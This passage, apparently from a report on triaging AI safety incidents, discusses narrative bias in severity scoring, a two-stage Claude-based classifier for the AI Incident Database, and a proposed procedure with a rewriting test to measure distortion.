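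Neither study used safety reports. A model that donates $5 gives up nothing, and its donations may be a poor guide to how it would score the severity of a software fault. Raiyan accessed the models in March and April 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. The results are a good reason to check an AI triager for this bias, but a company can't use them to calculate a correction factor for the model it uses today.

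### Rating severity without the commentary

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that applied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to every incident in the AI Incident Database. The model first reads the reports on an incident, summarises it, lists the harms mentioned and sorts the incident by type of risk. In a separate request, the model then rates how severe each harm was, using only the structured list from the first stage.

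Mylius separated the stages because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. Scoring is now closer to assessing a technical account than an emotional one. The separation isn't complete, because the model still processes the full reports in the first stage, and a gripping article could influence which harms it lists. The tool also records a short justification and a confidence rating for each decision, so a reviewer can trace an odd score to its source.

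Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. Differences were more common for harms that are hard to count. Mylius calls the patterns in the data illustrative until a fuller study checks them.

The comparison with a human doesn't show which of the two was right. The human read the original reports, including the commentary that the tool's second stage leaves out, so the storytelling could have caused some of the disagreement. Mylius could test this by asking a second group of people to rate the same structured lists. If their ratings were closer to the tool's, the commentary would probably explain part of the gap.

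The choice of fields also limits what the tool can find. It rates ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy, but not emotional dependence or psychological harm. Daniel's hospital stay might count as physical harm, but the finding in the monitoring table has no obvious category. Mylius also doesn't treat a given score in one category as equal to the same score in another, so the ratings alone can't rank a privacy breach against an injury.

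### A proposed procedure for a safety queue

The procedure proposed below combines the rewriting test with methods that have some support from the experiments. A company would need to try it before relying on it.

1. Score the fields first. One person turns each report into a form, and another scores the form before reading the narrative.
2. Read the narrative and revise the score if it contains new evidence. Record which estimate changed and why.
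3. Compare the leading findings side by side, with the priority of each already calculated.
4. Rewrite a sample of reports regularly, and check whether the original and the rewritten version get the same score.

Daniel's form would give his age, the chatbot's version, the number of sessions with unsafe replies, the evidence for his hospital admission and the estimated number of similar conversations. Each estimate would include a best guess, a low value and a high value. The scorer would choose the level of harm from written definitions. The scorer would not see a heading such as "teenage mental health", since a few words at a hospital check-in desk seem to have changed which tests doctors ordered. The form also needs an "other harm" field for new kinds of problems that nobody thought to list.

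In the second step, the analyst considers the story. If the transcript shows where the safeguard failed, the analyst can lower the estimate of staff days and cite the messages. To raise the estimate of harm per person after reading the mother's letter, the analyst has to write down what was in the letter but missing from the form. The analyst also writes down one reason the finding might deserve a lower rank. Staff would do the same for a dramatic test result about catastrophic risk.

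For the third step, the team would meet on a fixed day and review perhaps ten findings on one page, all in the same units. The Office of Evaluation Sciences similarly suggests that officials make government funding decisions together on one day. The form would calculate rates and priorities, and the software would shuffle the order for each reader, because people tend to remember the first and last items on a list. Findings that meet a rule for immediate escalation, such as the theft of a model, would bypass the meeting. Diffuse harms would go on the page whenever tolerance-based monitoring detected an abnormal change.

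The fourth step measures whether the first three are working. The company runs the rewriting test on each report in the sample, starting at intake so that the test includes the person who fills in the form. A colleague of the memo's writer checks that nothing useful has gone missing, and chance decides which team gets which version. With *n* pairs of scores, the average distortion is

$$D = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{S_i}{M_i}\right)$$

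where *S* is the priority score from the story and *M* the score from the memo. If *D* is 1, the telling makes no difference on average. If it is 1.2, stories score 20% higher than the same evidence told plainly.

The number of pairs needed depends on how much scores vary between teams that read the same text. Suppose two teams' scores typically differ by a factor of two. The company would then need fewer than 20 pairs to have about an 80% chance of detecting a distortion of two-thirds, which is enough to reverse the order of Daniel's case and the monitoring table. It would need about 190 pairs to have the same chance of detecting a distortion of 15%, which is how much doctors' testing increased after a memorable diagnosis. A small developer could manage the first test in a month or two, but the second might take a large developer most of a year.

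The sample should include plain reports rewritten as stories, since findings reported plainly may be losing out. It should also cover consumer harms, diffuse harms and catastrophic risks in similar numbers, with a separate *D* for each, because stories could raise the priority of one kind of finding and lower that of another, leaving an overall *D* of 1. If *D* came out at 1.3 for consumer harms and 1.0 for catastrophic risks, the company would have evidence from its own staff and reports of the bias that people worry about. It could then change the form or the instructions and run the test again.
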